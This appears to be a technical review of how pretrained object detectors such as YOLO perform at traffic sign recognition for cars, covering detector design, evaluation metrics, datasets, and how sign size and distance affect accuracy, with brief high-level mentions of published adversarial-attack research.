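# Reliability of Pretrained Object Detectors for Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving

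## How a car's camera system finds a traffic sign

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the task of finding a traffic sign in a camera image and identifying its type. Carmakers sell it as a driver-assistance function. A camera behind the windshield films the road ahead, software detects signs such as stop signs and speed limits, and the car shows them to the driver or, in more automated vehicles, slows or stops in response. The function is common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) searched the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of windshield cameras for TSR at thirteen or more. Carmakers keep their software closed, so studies of how TSR works and fails rely mostly on open models that researchers train and test themselves.

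The core of such software is usually an object detector, a neural network that takes in an image and outputs boxes around objects, each with a class label and a confidence score. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) notes that signs have features that should make them easier to detect, since they are rigid and flat, come in a few colours and shapes, and are designed by road authorities to stand out. The paper also lists what makes the task hard: billboards and banners resemble signs; many sign types differ only in a detail; glare, damage and branches can obscure signs; and most signs are small in the image. A sign typically fills about 0.2% of a road scene, according to *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (Maruf, Sadaf and colleagues, 2026).

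### One network or two

In the simpler of the two common designs, one network both locates and classifies signs. Maruf and colleagues built a system of this type. Their software first shrinks the image to fit a square of 640 by 640 pixels, keeping the proportions and padding the empty strips. A frame 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high shrinks to a third of its width, so a sign 30 pixels across is only 10 pixels across when it reaches the network. The network then outputs boxes, each labelled with a sign class. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) uses much the same design with an older detector and a set of Chinese road images. The list of possible classes is fixed during training and can be short. The version that Maruf and colleagues trained on Bangladeshi roads distinguishes 15 sign classes, and the German version distinguishes only four broad groups.

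In the second design, a detector marks every sign simply as "sign", software cuts each box out of the frame, and a separate classifier identifies the type of sign in each crop. Ertler and colleagues first tried the simpler design, giving their detector 314 labels, one for each of 313 sign types and one for "other sign", but the results were not acceptable. They suspected that the classification step handled small signs badly, and that most signs in any training batch were "other sign", which left few examples of the other types. So they put a small network of seven convolution layers behind the detector and fed it crops in balanced batches. The network also has a second output that estimates whether the crop contains a sign.

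On a Chinese benchmark, the combination scored 89.9 on a 100-point accuracy scale (explained below), while the benchmark makers' baseline scored 81.6. The two systems were about equally good at finding signs, so the gain came from naming them more accurately.

When separate models detect and classify signs, the detector's errors carry over to the classifier. A sign that the detector misses never reaches the classifier, and a badly placed box may include only part of the sign, along with some background. Both designs depend heavily on the boxes, which are always upright rectangles, even when the sign is a triangle or an octagon.

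### Inside a single-stage detector

A single-stage detector predicts boxes and labels in one pass over the image. The best-known family is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). Ultralytics released the current generation, YOLO26, in January 2026 and has announced a successor, YOLO27, that is not yet available. *Ultralytics YOLO26*, by company employees Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), describes the current generation in detail. The description below follows YOLO26 and notes where older versions differ, because much of the research on signs used those.

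The network first passes the image through many layers of convolutions, which turn it into feature grids. Each cell holds a list of numbers summarising the patch of the image around it. A grid's stride is the distance in image pixels from one cell to the next. With strides of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, a 640-by-640 image yields grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, or 8,400 cells in all. The network uses the fine grid to detect small objects and the coarse ones to detect large objects.

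Every cell then predicts four numbers for a box and one score for each class, whether or not anything is there, so a detector with 80 classes outputs 84 numbers per cell. The four box numbers are the distances from the cell's centre to the left, top, right and bottom sides of the object, measured in strides. If a cell in the fine grid has its centre at pixel (404, 204) and predicts distances of 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, multiplying them by the stride of 8 gives 12, 16, 12 and 8 pixels. The box therefore runs from 392 to 416 across and from 188 to 212 down, which makes it a square with sides of 24 pixels. The distances need not be whole numbers, so the box's edges can fall anywhere. Engineers call this step box regression because the network estimates continuous quantities instead of choosing among labels.

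Older versions predict boxes differently. The YOLOv5 detector that Jia and colleagues used starts from three preset box shapes, called anchors, at each grid point. For each anchor, it predicts corrections to the shape, the probability that any object is there, and the probability of each class. YOLOv8 and YOLO11 have no anchors. They predict the distance from the cell to each side of the box by averaging over a probability distribution with 16 bins, which limits the box to 15 strides on each side of the cell. YOLO26 predicts each distance as a single number.

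During training, the software compares these predictions with boxes drawn by human annotators and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. It considers only cells whose centres lie inside an annotated box. A very small sign may contain no cell centre, a problem YOLO26 is meant to fix.

Most of the 8,400 predictions cover road, sky and trees and have scores near zero. The software discards every prediction that scores below a confidence threshold, such as 0.25. A lower threshold keeps more faint, distant signs but also more false alarms.

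What survives still contains duplicates, because several neighbouring cells often report the same sign. Removing them calls for a measure of how far two boxes coincide. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the boxes overlap divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / (area of box A + area of box B − area of overlap)

IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the sign is really four pixels further right and four pixels lower than the 24-pixel box from above. Each box covers 576 pixels, and they overlap in a 20-by-20 square, or 400 pixels. Together they cover 576 + 576 − 400 = 752 pixels, so the IoU is 400/752, or 0.53. One more pixel of error in each direction lowers it to 0.46.

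Detectors traditionally remove duplicate boxes with non-maximum suppression (NMS). The software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of that class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the next highest box left. YOLO26 does not use NMS by default. Its training assigns a single prediction to each object, and the network outputs at most 300 boxes per image. An optional mode with denser output and NMS is slightly more accurate. Ultralytics' *COCO Dataset* gives the largest model's scores on the general benchmark COCO as 57.5 with this mode and 56.9 without it.

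### Other families of detector

A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies each region and refines its box. The extra step makes the detector slower but has traditionally made it more accurate. Wang and colleagues therefore describe single-stage detectors as fast and two-stage detectors as accurate, though Ertler and colleagues name a single-stage model, RetinaNet, that beats Faster R-CNN. "Two-stage" refers to steps inside the detector, while the crop-and-classify pipeline adds a second network after it. Ertler and colleagues use both, with a Faster R-CNN to find the signs and their small classifier to name them.

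Transformer detectors began with a model called DETR. They use a fixed set of "queries", each of which yields one object or none, and training pairs every real object with exactly one query. They use no anchors and don't need to suppress duplicates. Jocher and colleagues acknowledge that real-time versions such as RT-DETR have narrowed the accuracy gap with convolutional detectors, but object that these models often need large pretrained components and operations that small in-vehicle or mobile chips support poorly. Jocher and colleagues work for the company that makes a rival detector, but their point about hardware matters for cars.

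### What "pretrained" can mean

A pretrained detector comes with weights from earlier training on a general dataset, most often COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of 330,000 everyday photographs. People then do such different things with it that the word "pretrained" alone is not very informative.

Some systems use a detector pretrained on COCO without modifying it. The detector can then report only the 80 classes that COCO's annotators labelled. The list in Ultralytics' documentation includes traffic lights, fire hydrants and parking meters, but the only traffic sign on it is the stop sign. The detector has no label for yield or speed limit signs, so at best it ignores them and at worst it labels them as something else.

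The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on images from the new task. An engineer loads the old weights, replaces the outputs for the old classes with outputs for sign classes, and continues training. In the system of Maruf and colleagues, 1,399 of 1,411 groups of parameters came from the pretrained model, and only the remaining twelve started from random values. An engineer can also start from weights learned on other traffic sign images. Ertler and colleagues trained the same detector on Chinese signs twice, once starting from weights learned on ImageNet, a general photograph collection, and once from weights learned on their own worldwide sign images. The detector that started from ImageNet weights scored 91.3, while the one that started from sign weights scored 97.6 with half as many training rounds on the Chinese images.

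A newer practice is to prompt the detector with text. In these "open-vocabulary" models, such as Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and the YOLO26 variant YOLOE-26, a text encoder turns a phrase such as "yield sign" into a vector. The detector computes a vector of the same length for each grid cell, and the better the two vectors match, the higher the cell's score for that phrase. Adding a class requires no retraining. Jocher and colleagues warn that text prompts work poorly for objects that a short description does not capture. Ultralytics launched a larger model of this kind on December 2, 2026. In its announcement, IT Business Net's *Ultralytics Launches Its Own Vision-Language Models* (2026), the company promises detections without labelled examples and suggests using them to label a dataset for training an ordinary YOLO model. The announcement contains no results for road signs.

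A report that "a pretrained detector missed the sign" can therefore describe different kinds of failure. An unchanged COCO model is certain to miss a speed limit sign, while a miss by a model fine-tuned on speed limits is a failure that the training should have prevented.

### How researchers score a detector

Ertler and colleagues follow the common rule that a predicted box is right if its IoU with an annotated sign is above 0.5. Each sign can have only one match, so a second box on the same sign counts as a false detection. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector found. If a set of images contains ten signs and the detector reports eight boxes, six of them right, precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.60.

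Both ratios depend on the confidence threshold, so researchers prefer a number that covers all thresholds. They sort the detections from most to least confident and plot precision against recall after each one. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve, and mAP is the mean of AP over all classes. Papers report mAP on a scale of either 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, by Padilla, Netto and da Silva, shows that two ways of interpolating the curve give different AP values for the same detections.

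The IoU threshold makes a bigger difference. The COCO benchmark's main metric averages AP over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and COCO also reports AP at 0.50 alone and at a "strict" 0.75, as the table of metrics in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* shows. The box in the worked example, with its IoU of 0.53, counts as a success at 0.50, but at the nine higher thresholds it counts as both a false detection and a missed sign. Maruf and colleagues report 84.0 for German signs at a threshold of 0.50, while the largest YOLO26 scores 57.5 on COCO. This does not show that their small detector is better, because the thresholds, images and classes all differ.

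COCO also scores small, medium and large objects separately. Small objects have an area under 32 by 32 pixels, medium objects range from there to 96 by 96, and large objects are anything above that. A typical sign takes up 0.2% of the scene, which in a 640-by-640 image is about 820 pixels, or a square less than 29 pixels on a side. It therefore counts as small in COCO, and detectors do worst on small objects.

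### The datasets that recur

Most published results on signs are based on a few image collections. The counts below come mainly from the overview by Ertler and colleagues.

- **GTSRB**, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, consists of about 39,000 cropped signs in 43 classes. It tests naming only, since someone has already found the sign.
- **GTSDB**, its detection counterpart, has 900 full German road scenes.
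- **TT100K** (Tsinghua-Tencent 100K) has 100,000 Chinese street images, of which 10,000 contain signs. Only 45 of its 221 classes have more than 100 examples.
- **The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset** has 100,000 street-level images from all over the world and 313 sign classes.
- **LISA** has 6,610 American images in 47 classes, many of them successive video frames of the same sign.
- **ARTS**, the Automotive Repository of Traffic Signs, holds annotated road images from the United States.
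- **BDD100K** is a large collection of American driving video, with boxes around signs but no sign types.

Recall measures the share of annotated signs that a detector finds, so it depends on which signs the annotators marked, and that varies between datasets. TT100K covers only standard circular and triangular signs. The Mapillary annotators also marked direction boards, highway shields and information panels, but they had instructions to add a missing sign only if its shorter side exceeded 10 pixels. Overlooking an unmarked sign does not lower a detector's score, and finding one may be penalized as a false detection.

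## Four views on how these detectors can be trusted

Researchers on traffic sign recognition broadly accept that detectors miss some signs and misplace some boxes, but they disagree about what to do. Some want to train detectors on more and better sign images. Others want detectors to output a sign's outline instead of a box. A third group accepts the errors and designs the rest of the car to tolerate them. A fourth thinks that counting errors in single images is the wrong way to judge a car. Several of the researchers below hold parts of more than one view.

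### Train on signs

In *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition*, Tabernik and Skočaj (2019) set out to detect 200 categories of Slovenian sign, many of which vary in text, colour and proportions. Writing detection rules by hand for each category would take a long time, and signs differ between countries. A network can adapt to this variety by learning from real examples. Tabernik and Skočaj attributed the limits of such networks largely to a shortage of data, because a network with tens of millions of parameters needs many examples of every category and no public dataset had enough. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet reduces this need but doesn't remove it. They therefore used about 7,000 annotated images and, for the rarer categories, pasted distorted copies of real signs into street scenes until each had at least 200 examples.

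The other half of their argument concerns the detector itself, a two-stage model called Mask R-CNN. It trains on randomly chosen image regions. Many candidate regions overlap a large object and only a few overlap a small one, so it trains mostly on large objects. Background regions also far outnumber regions with signs. Tabernik and Skočaj gave every object the same number of regions, reduced the weight of background regions, and let ten times as many proposals through when the detector runs. They cared most about the proposal stage, because the second stage can't recover a sign missed there.

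People who build single-stage detectors for signs reason in much the same way. Maruf and colleagues argue that YOLOv10 does little to refine features in its earliest layers, so the weak features of a small or faded sign can disappear before reaching the deeper layers. They add a block at the network's input to fix this. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) lists other adaptations of YOLO, which it says dominate recent research. Among them, YOLO-TS changes the resolution of the feature grids to suit small signs, and YOLO-LLTS enhances dark images. If every kind of failure has a cause in the data, the resolution or the architecture, engineers can fix the causes one at a time.

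*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) offers some recent support. Its detector, trained on one collection of driving images, did worse on a second collection recorded with an identical sensor configuration, then improved sharply after also training on the second. Because the sensors were the same, the paper attributes the gap to the data. This is good evidence that retraining works, but the initial drop is also a warning, because a car can't stop to retrain when it reaches an unfamiliar kind of road.

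### Return the outline of the sign

*Simultaneous Traffic Sign Detection and Boundary Estimation using Convolutional Neural Network* (Lee and Kim, 2018) treats signs as landmarks that a car can use to build a map and locate itself on it. To place a sign in three dimensions, the software has to find the same corners of the sign in several frames and triangulate from the camera's positions. This requires corners accurate to about a pixel, which an upright bounding box doesn't provide because its corners often lie on the background.

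One alternative is segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as sign or not sign. Lee and Kim object that this is slow and that the resulting patch may not have the shape of a sign, because a branch or a neighbouring sign can distort it. Regulations prescribe the shapes of signs, so the outlines are known in advance. Signs are also flat, so four points are enough to determine how one appears from any angle. Their detector therefore predicts four points and a shape class, and software uses these to project the known outline into the image. This is a strong argument for signs, but it wouldn't work for pedestrians, who have no fixed outline.

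The drawback is that training requires labels for the corners of the signs. The German detection benchmark and LISA have only boxes, so Lee and Kim could not train on them. Instead, they collected 37,079 road scenes around San Diego and annotated the corners.

*Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (Rezaei, 2026) makes more limited use of shape. The system, from a 2019 master's thesis, keeps the ordinary bounding box, converts its contents to black and white, and compares them with a template for the predicted sign class. A poor match suggests that the label is wrong, but the check doesn't move a misplaced box, which also puts the sign out of line with the template.

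### Put a limit on the error

The argument for bounding error comes from safety engineering. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) starts from ISO 21448, a standard on hazards caused by a function's limitations, such as a detector's inaccuracy. Engineers who follow the standard must show that improper detection is sufficiently rare, so they must define proper detection, and they commonly use a machine-learning score such as mAP to do so. Cheng and colleagues object that this makes safety depend on perfecting the detector, which nobody has come close to doing.

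They also object that IoU does not measure danger. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A predicted box of the same height but 30 pixels wide, inside the true one, has an IoU of 0.75. Software that treats everything outside the predicted box as free road may steer into the part of the pedestrian left outside it. A predicted box of 80 by 130 pixels that encloses the pedestrian has an IoU of 0.38, yet a car that stays out of that box will not hit the pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues therefore define a safe detection as one whose box contains the whole pedestrian. They measure how far the network's boxes fall short on the training images and enlarge every later box accordingly, without retraining the network.

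Such a simple definition also lets a computer check the argument built on it. When Cheng and colleagues wrote their argument in formal logic, the proof failed until they added a premise missing from their informal version: the boxes drawn by human annotators must themselves enclose the pedestrians.

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, replace the measured enlargement with a proven one, which holds as long as IoU never falls below a known limit. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path, usually keeps some distance from obstacles anyway, and they count that distance towards the total. The guarantee doesn't cover objects that the detector misses, because they have no box to enlarge. Schuster and colleagues leave such misses to future work.

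Other researchers offer weaker guarantees or bound different quantities. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a statistical method that uses errors on held-out examples to set margins around a bounding box. Allowing each side a 2.5% chance of error is enough to be 90% sure of covering all four sides. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use "perception contracts". A contract specifies the range of outputs a vision system may give in each true situation, and the controller must stay safe across that range. Their test case is cruise control.

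Nearly all of this work is about objects a car must avoid hitting. But a car must read signs, and enlarging the box around a speed limit doesn't make the number more legible. The closest equivalent for signs is probably the system in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which enlarges each detected region before a separate classifier names the sign. The extra border gives the classifier some context and makes it less sensitive to jitter in the box. This design also allows for error in the box, but without a proven limit.

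### Judge the whole vehicle

A car approaching a stop sign records many frames of it. Researchers usually score a detector, or an attack on one, by averaging over those frames. Wang and colleagues argue that such averages can be badly misleading because many commercial cars use spatial memorization. Once such a car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it passes the sign. They inferred this from tests on four production car models, three of which behaved this way.

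If a car remembers signs, a single detection in time may be enough. If a detector finds a sign in only half of all frames and the car gets ten independent looks, the chance of missing the sign every time is one in 1,024. But the car also remembers false detections. If each look has a 1% chance of producing a false sign, the chance of at least one in ten looks is nearly 10%. Real frames are not independent, since glare or a branch that hides a sign in one frame often hides it in the next, so the true benefit of memory is smaller than this arithmetic suggests. Even so, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas making a false sign appear takes only one success.

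The vehicle-level case rests on tracking as well as memory. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, followed the consequences of missed stop signs through tracking, planning and braking in simulation. The outcome there depends on whether the car has begun to track the sign before the car reaches its minimum braking distance. Misses further away do no harm if the detector finds the sign in time. *SoK* (2022) also gives tracking as the main reason attacks on stop signs had little effect on a simulated car.

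The car may still be unsafe. Wang, Luo and colleagues later designed attacks that took the whole vehicle into account, and these made the simulated car run stop signs. The claim is that reliability should be measured in the whole vehicle, and the results can be bad as well as good.

### Where the views fit together

These views are largely compatible. Lee and Kim fine-tune a network pretrained on ImageNet, so their proposal is a kind of retraining with richer labels. The tight polygons that Tabernik and Skočaj drew around their signs are close to the labels that Lee and Kim need. Better training also helps anyone who wants a bound, since a detector that reliably reaches a higher IoU needs its boxes enlarged less.

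Memory and bounds also complement each other, because enlargement compensates for a box in the wrong place and memory helps when a frame has no box. *Beyond Benchmarks* already combines tolerance for box error with tracking. Its system runs the detector only every few frames and relies on a tracker in between. Tabernik and Skočaj likewise expect that detection over several video frames would reduce their remaining errors. However, they built their system for keeping an inventory of road signs, and inventory software can examine a whole recording before it decides, while a car has to decide before it reaches the sign.

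### The questions that divide them

**Does retraining close the gap?** Retraining can make up for a lack of examples, but it can't add detail that a small sign lacks in the image. *Unleashing the Capabilities of Large Vision-Language Models for Intelligent Perception* (2026) reports large gains from fine-tuning on roadside objects and attributes the remaining failures to both small samples and small objects. Tabernik and Skočaj left signs under 30 pixels out of training and testing because their network shrinks a patch of 32 by 32 pixels to a single feature cell. A retrained detector may also have to work in new places, but Maruf and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test transfer between datasets.

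Whether box error matters downstream depends on what the next component does with the box. It matters for Lee and Kim because errors in the corners cause errors in the map they build. A car that only displays the speed limit may need only a crop that contains the number. Papers that report only detection scores leave out how the box will be used.

**Does detector error weaken attacks?** Imprecise detection could make attacks harder, but it is not a reliable defence. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) found that the altered signs of the time did not disrupt detection from a moving platform, and suggested that the patterns worked only from a small range of distances. Later that year, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) added that a detector places its own box, and not very accurately, which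 ought to disrupt an attacker's pattern. They then built patterns that fooled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO, including on physical objects. A detector that often misses unaltered signs could also make an attack look more successful than it was.

**Can component scores support a safety case?** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point to an earlier template with a limit on crashes per million miles at the top and, at the bottom, a claim that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template doesn't show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate. *EPSM* (2025) makes the related point that systems with high precision and recall can still make errors that lead to severe accidents.

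Salay and colleagues think engineers can connect component scores to safety by working out which sequences of errors cause a crash in a given situation, such as failing to detect an oncoming car while waiting to turn left, and then measuring how often the detector produces those sequences. Cheng and colleagues also want to keep component scores but redefine them in terms of safety. Either approach is harder for signs because, as the work on vehicle memory shows, the same number of missed frames can be harmless or dangerous depending on whether the car detected the sign in time to stop.

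## How much small size and distance cost, and what retraining recovers

A sign's size in pixels determines how much detail is available to a detector, and that size depends on the lens, the image width and the sign's distance from the camera.

### From metres to pixels

For a flat sign that faces the camera, similar triangles give its width in the image:

w = fW/Z

W is the real width of the sign, Z is its distance, and f is the focal length of the camera in pixels. The focal length equals half the image width divided by the tangent of half the viewing angle, so a camera with a 60-degree view and an image 1,280 pixels wide has f = 640/tan 30°, or about 1,109 pixels.

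A sign 0.75 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres is then about 17 pixels wide (1,109 × 0.75/50). If the software shrinks the image to a width of 640 pixels, the sign shrinks to about 8 pixels, the width of one cell in the finest grid of a typical YOLO detector. A car reaches the sign in 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h and in 1.5 seconds at 120 km/h.

| Distance | Time to the sign at 50 km/h | Width in the 1,280-pixel image | Width after shrinking to 640 |
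|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 7.2 s | 8.3 px | 4.2 px |
| 50 m | 3.6 s | 16.6 px | 8.3 px |
| 25 m | 1.8 s | 33.3 px | 16.6 px |
| 10 m | 0.7 s | 83 px | 42 px |

In the full 1,280-pixel image, this sign stays below COCO's 32-pixel limit for small objects until the car is 26 metres away, less than two seconds before it passes the sign. The sign reaches 96 pixels, COCO's threshold for large objects, only within 9 metres, when a sign 5 metres to one side of the camera is already at the edge of the picture. For ordinary signs and a camera like this one, a detector's score on small objects therefore matters far more than its score on large objects, which hardly matters.

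The sign's width in pixels also depends on the lens. With a 120-degree view, the focal length falls to 370 pixels, and the sign at 50 metres is only 5.5 pixels wide before any shrinking. With a 30-degree view, it is 36 pixels wide, but a sign 5 metres to the side leaves the picture when the car is still 19 metres away.

### Where a small sign gets lost

Several steps between the camera and the final list of detections lose information about a distant sign. The first, shrinking the image, leaves the sign in the example with about 69 of its 276 pixels, so a digit a quarter as wide as the sign is two pixels across.

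The network then downsamples further. The sign covers about one cell in the stride-8 grid, a quarter of a cell at stride 16, and a sixteenth at stride 32. Each cell's values also summarise the surroundings, so the sign's few pixels mix with the pole, leaves or sky behind it.

Small signs also give an anchor-free detector less to learn from, because few cell centres lie inside their boxes. A square box of width w contains (w/s)² centres on average, where s is the grid's stride. In the finest grid, where s is 8 pixels, an 8.3-pixel sign contains about 1.1 centres, while a car 64 pixels across contains 64. A 6-pixel sign contains 0.56 on average, so 44% of signs that size will be positioned where they contain none.

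Detectors that use anchors, or preset boxes, have a similar difficulty. A 32-by-32-pixel anchor that encloses an 8-by-8 sign has an IoU with it of 64/1,024, or 0.06. If training requires an IoU of, say, 0.5 for a match, that anchor is treated as background. In *Evaluating and Bench-marking Object Detection Models for Traffic Sign and Traffic Light*, Mishra, Kumar and colleagues give this as the reason an anchor-free model, CenterNet, did well on distant traffic lights. On one German-made dataset of American traffic lights, CenterNet scored 52.7 and Faster R-CNN 37.2. However, Cascade R-CNN uses anchors and scored 52.6, so a poor fit between anchors and objects can't be the whole explanation.

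With so few matching cells, a small sign contributes little to the total error minimized in training, which is why Tabernik and Skočaj rebalanced theirs. A newer experiment suggests that rebalancing by size doesn't always help. Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, trained detectors on aerial photographs, which contain many tiny objects but no road signs seen from a car. In one version, training at each zoom level used only objects in a suitable range of sizes. This version did better on large objects and worse on small ones, and all five training variants ended within 0.31 points of one another.

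The confidence threshold causes the last loss, because it removes many faint signs along with the false alarms. *DORIE* (Katsamenis, Bakalos and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve YOLO models on images of a Spanish motorway. When one model reported a sign from a mixed group called "other", it was right 97% of the time. But its F1 score for this group, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was only 26 out of 100, which implies that it found about 15% of those signs.

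Becker and colleagues measured how steeply these losses rise as objects shrink. Their detector found 25% of objects at 5.6 pixels in the network's input, 50% at 8.7 pixels and 75% at 14.3. For the example camera and a 640-pixel input, those sizes correspond to distances of about 74, 48 and 29 metres. If the same curve held for signs, the chance of detecting one in a single frame would rise from 25% roughly five seconds before the car reached it to 75% roughly two seconds before. Signs may be easier to detect than objects photographed from a drone, because they have bold colours and stand apart from one another.

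In the same study, Becker and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of lost pixels from other difficulties. When they halved the resolution of large objects, recall fell only from 0.825 to 0.800. Recall was 0.710 for objects that were originally small and had been enlarged to the same apparent size. They attribute most of this difference to the objects themselves, since small ones are more often crowded or partly hidden. Distant signs probably have some of the same problems, because more traffic and foliage can come between them and the camera.

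### Scores by object size

*Benchmarking Established and Recent Object Detectors for Road Scene Detection* (Bernotas, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on pretrained detectors. Bernotas fine-tuned each of five detectors pretrained on COCO on 60,000 images from BDD100K and tested them on 10,000 others. Signs form a single class and make up 34,908 of the 185,526 annotated objects in the test images. Shrinking the images to the network's input width of 640 pixels removed about three quarters of their pixels, as in the worked example.

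The scores below are AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The three size columns cover all ten classes in the test, from cars to traffic lights, while the last column covers signs of every size.

| Detector | Small | Medium | Large | Signs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 0.128 | 0.341 | 0.524 | 0.368 |
| YOLOv12s | 0.104 | 0.337 | 0.544 | 0.347 |
| YOLOv8s | 0.103 | 0.337 | 0.546 | 0.342 |
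| Faster R-CNN | 0.053 | 0.219 | 0.445 | 0.228 |
| RetinaNet | 0.016 | 0.122 | 0.296 | 0.106 |

After fine-tuning on a large collection of road images, even the best detector scores less than half as well on small objects as on medium ones. Bernotas measured object size before shrinking the images, so a "small" object was under about 16 pixels across when it reached the network. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a one-pixel error lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one.

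RT-DETR-L scored higher on signs than on pedestrians (0.324) or traffic lights (0.243). The ranking of the detectors is less reliable than the gap between sizes, because Bernotas trained each model only once and the two weakest were trained with different software from the other three. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, RT-DETR-L found 81% of all objects and YOLOv8s found 68%, but only 51% of RT-DETR-L's boxes were right, compared with 75% for YOLOv8s.

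The AI City Challenge, a yearly contest in traffic vision, produced a similar pattern in 2026 with stronger competition. *DRAFE* (Agbobli, Agorku and colleagues, 2026) reports the leaderboard for its track on detection across cities, where the winning team scored 0.611 on large objects, 0.304 on medium ones and 0.092 on small ones. The contest covered nine kinds of vehicle and people but no signs, so its results are evidence only about small road objects in general.

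Agbobli and colleagues came sixth by merging the output of three detectors, a method that can't recover a tiny object all three miss. Compared with their best single detector, merging raised the score by 0.018 on large objects and by 0.001 on small ones.

Two other recent studies include signs but give no scores by size. Katsamenis and colleagues divide signs into four groups by type, and Maruf and colleagues report scores by class for Bangladesh, China and Germany. The Chinese test set would suit a comparison by size, since its makers balanced it across five sizes of sign, but Maruf and colleagues give only one score per type. The motorway study still provides a good deal of evidence about size, because its researchers trained every model at two resolutions.

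### What more pixels buy, and what they cost

The motorway images are 5,568 pixels wide. Katsamenis and colleagues shrank them to a width of 640 for one set of models and 1,280 for another. Doubling the input width doubles the width of every sign in pixels, much as halving the distance would. These are the results for YOLOv8l, the best model overall, with AP at an IoU threshold of 0.50 on a scale of 0 to 100:

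| Sign group | Signs in the test set | Input 640 wide | Input 1,280 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitory | 41 | 48.7 | 83.1 |
| Danger | 16 | 31.0 | 92.7 |
| Mandatory | 27 | 53.7 | 85.6 |
| Other | 40 | 38.4 | 71.5 |

Every group gained more than 30 points. The striking figure for danger signs is based on only 16 signs, of which the larger-input model found 14. The images also come from a single 77.5-kilometre stretch of road, captured at one frame per second, and the researchers divided every section of the route between the training and test sets. Consecutive frames of the same sign could therefore appear in both sets. This probably raises the scores in both columns, so the difference between the columns is more reliable than the scores themselves.

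Larger inputs take longer to process. On a Tesla T4, a modest data-centre chip, YOLOv8m took 19.6 milliseconds per image at the lower resolution and 67.2 at the higher. The slowest model, YOLOv12l, went from 41 to 245 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 3.4 metres in the longer time. Choosing a smaller model can offset this delay. The smallest YOLOv8 at 1,280 pixels beat the largest at 640 on all four sign groups and took 13.8 milliseconds instead of 32.9.

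Becker and colleagues found the same on drone photographs, where a small model at high resolution beat a medium one at lower resolution for about equal computation. Their main subject was slicing, a popular remedy in which software cuts the image into overlapping tiles, runs the detector on each tile and merges the results. Each tile shows its part of the scene at a larger scale. Studies of slicing often compare it with a single pass over a heavily shrunken image, and that comparison credits slicing with a gain that a larger input would also bring. Becker and colleagues compared both remedies directly. The figures below are for the YOLOv10s detector on a fast desktop graphics card, with AP averaged over the ten IoU thresholds:

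| Method | AP, all objects | AP, objects under 16 pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, 640 pixels | 22.9 | 6.9 | 4.8 ms |
| One pass, 1,280 pixels | 33.7 | 14.9 | 6.3 ms |
| One pass, 2,048 pixels | 38.5 | 19.5 | 10.7 ms |
| 1,280-pixel pass plus tiles | 35.0 | 18.5 | 49.9 ms |

One pass at 2,048 pixels was more accurate than the tiled method and almost five times as fast. This held for every detector the researchers could train at that size. The gains shrink at larger sizes, and going from 2,048 to 2,560 pixels added only one more point.

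Slicing helped on a second collection of aerial images, each several thousand pixels wide, because the graphics card didn't have enough memory to train on whole images at full size. Slicing combined with a new way of merging the tiles beat the best single pass by at least 4.3 points for all five detectors. A car's camera image is usually much closer to the first case, since a frame 1,280 or 1,920 pixels wide fits into one pass. A car also needs its answer quickly, and Becker and colleagues recommend the single pass where latency matters more than the last few points of accuracy.

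A finer detection layer spreads a small sign over more grid cells, but it does not restore detail lost when the image was shrunk. Adding a grid with a stride of 4 to a 640-pixel detector adds 25,600 cells to the usual 8,400, so the 8-pixel sign covers about four cells instead of one. Katsamenis and colleagues describe one such design and list extra fine layers as future work, but they did not measure the gain.

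Indirect evidence suggests that more grid cells per object help even without new detail. A typical drone photograph in the first collection is only about 1,360 pixels on its long side, so raising the input from 1,280 to 2,048 pixels mostly enlarged existing pixels. Accuracy still rose by nearly five points. If a car's camera is no sharper than its detector's input, enlarging the image or adding a finer grid may be worth trying before buying a better camera.

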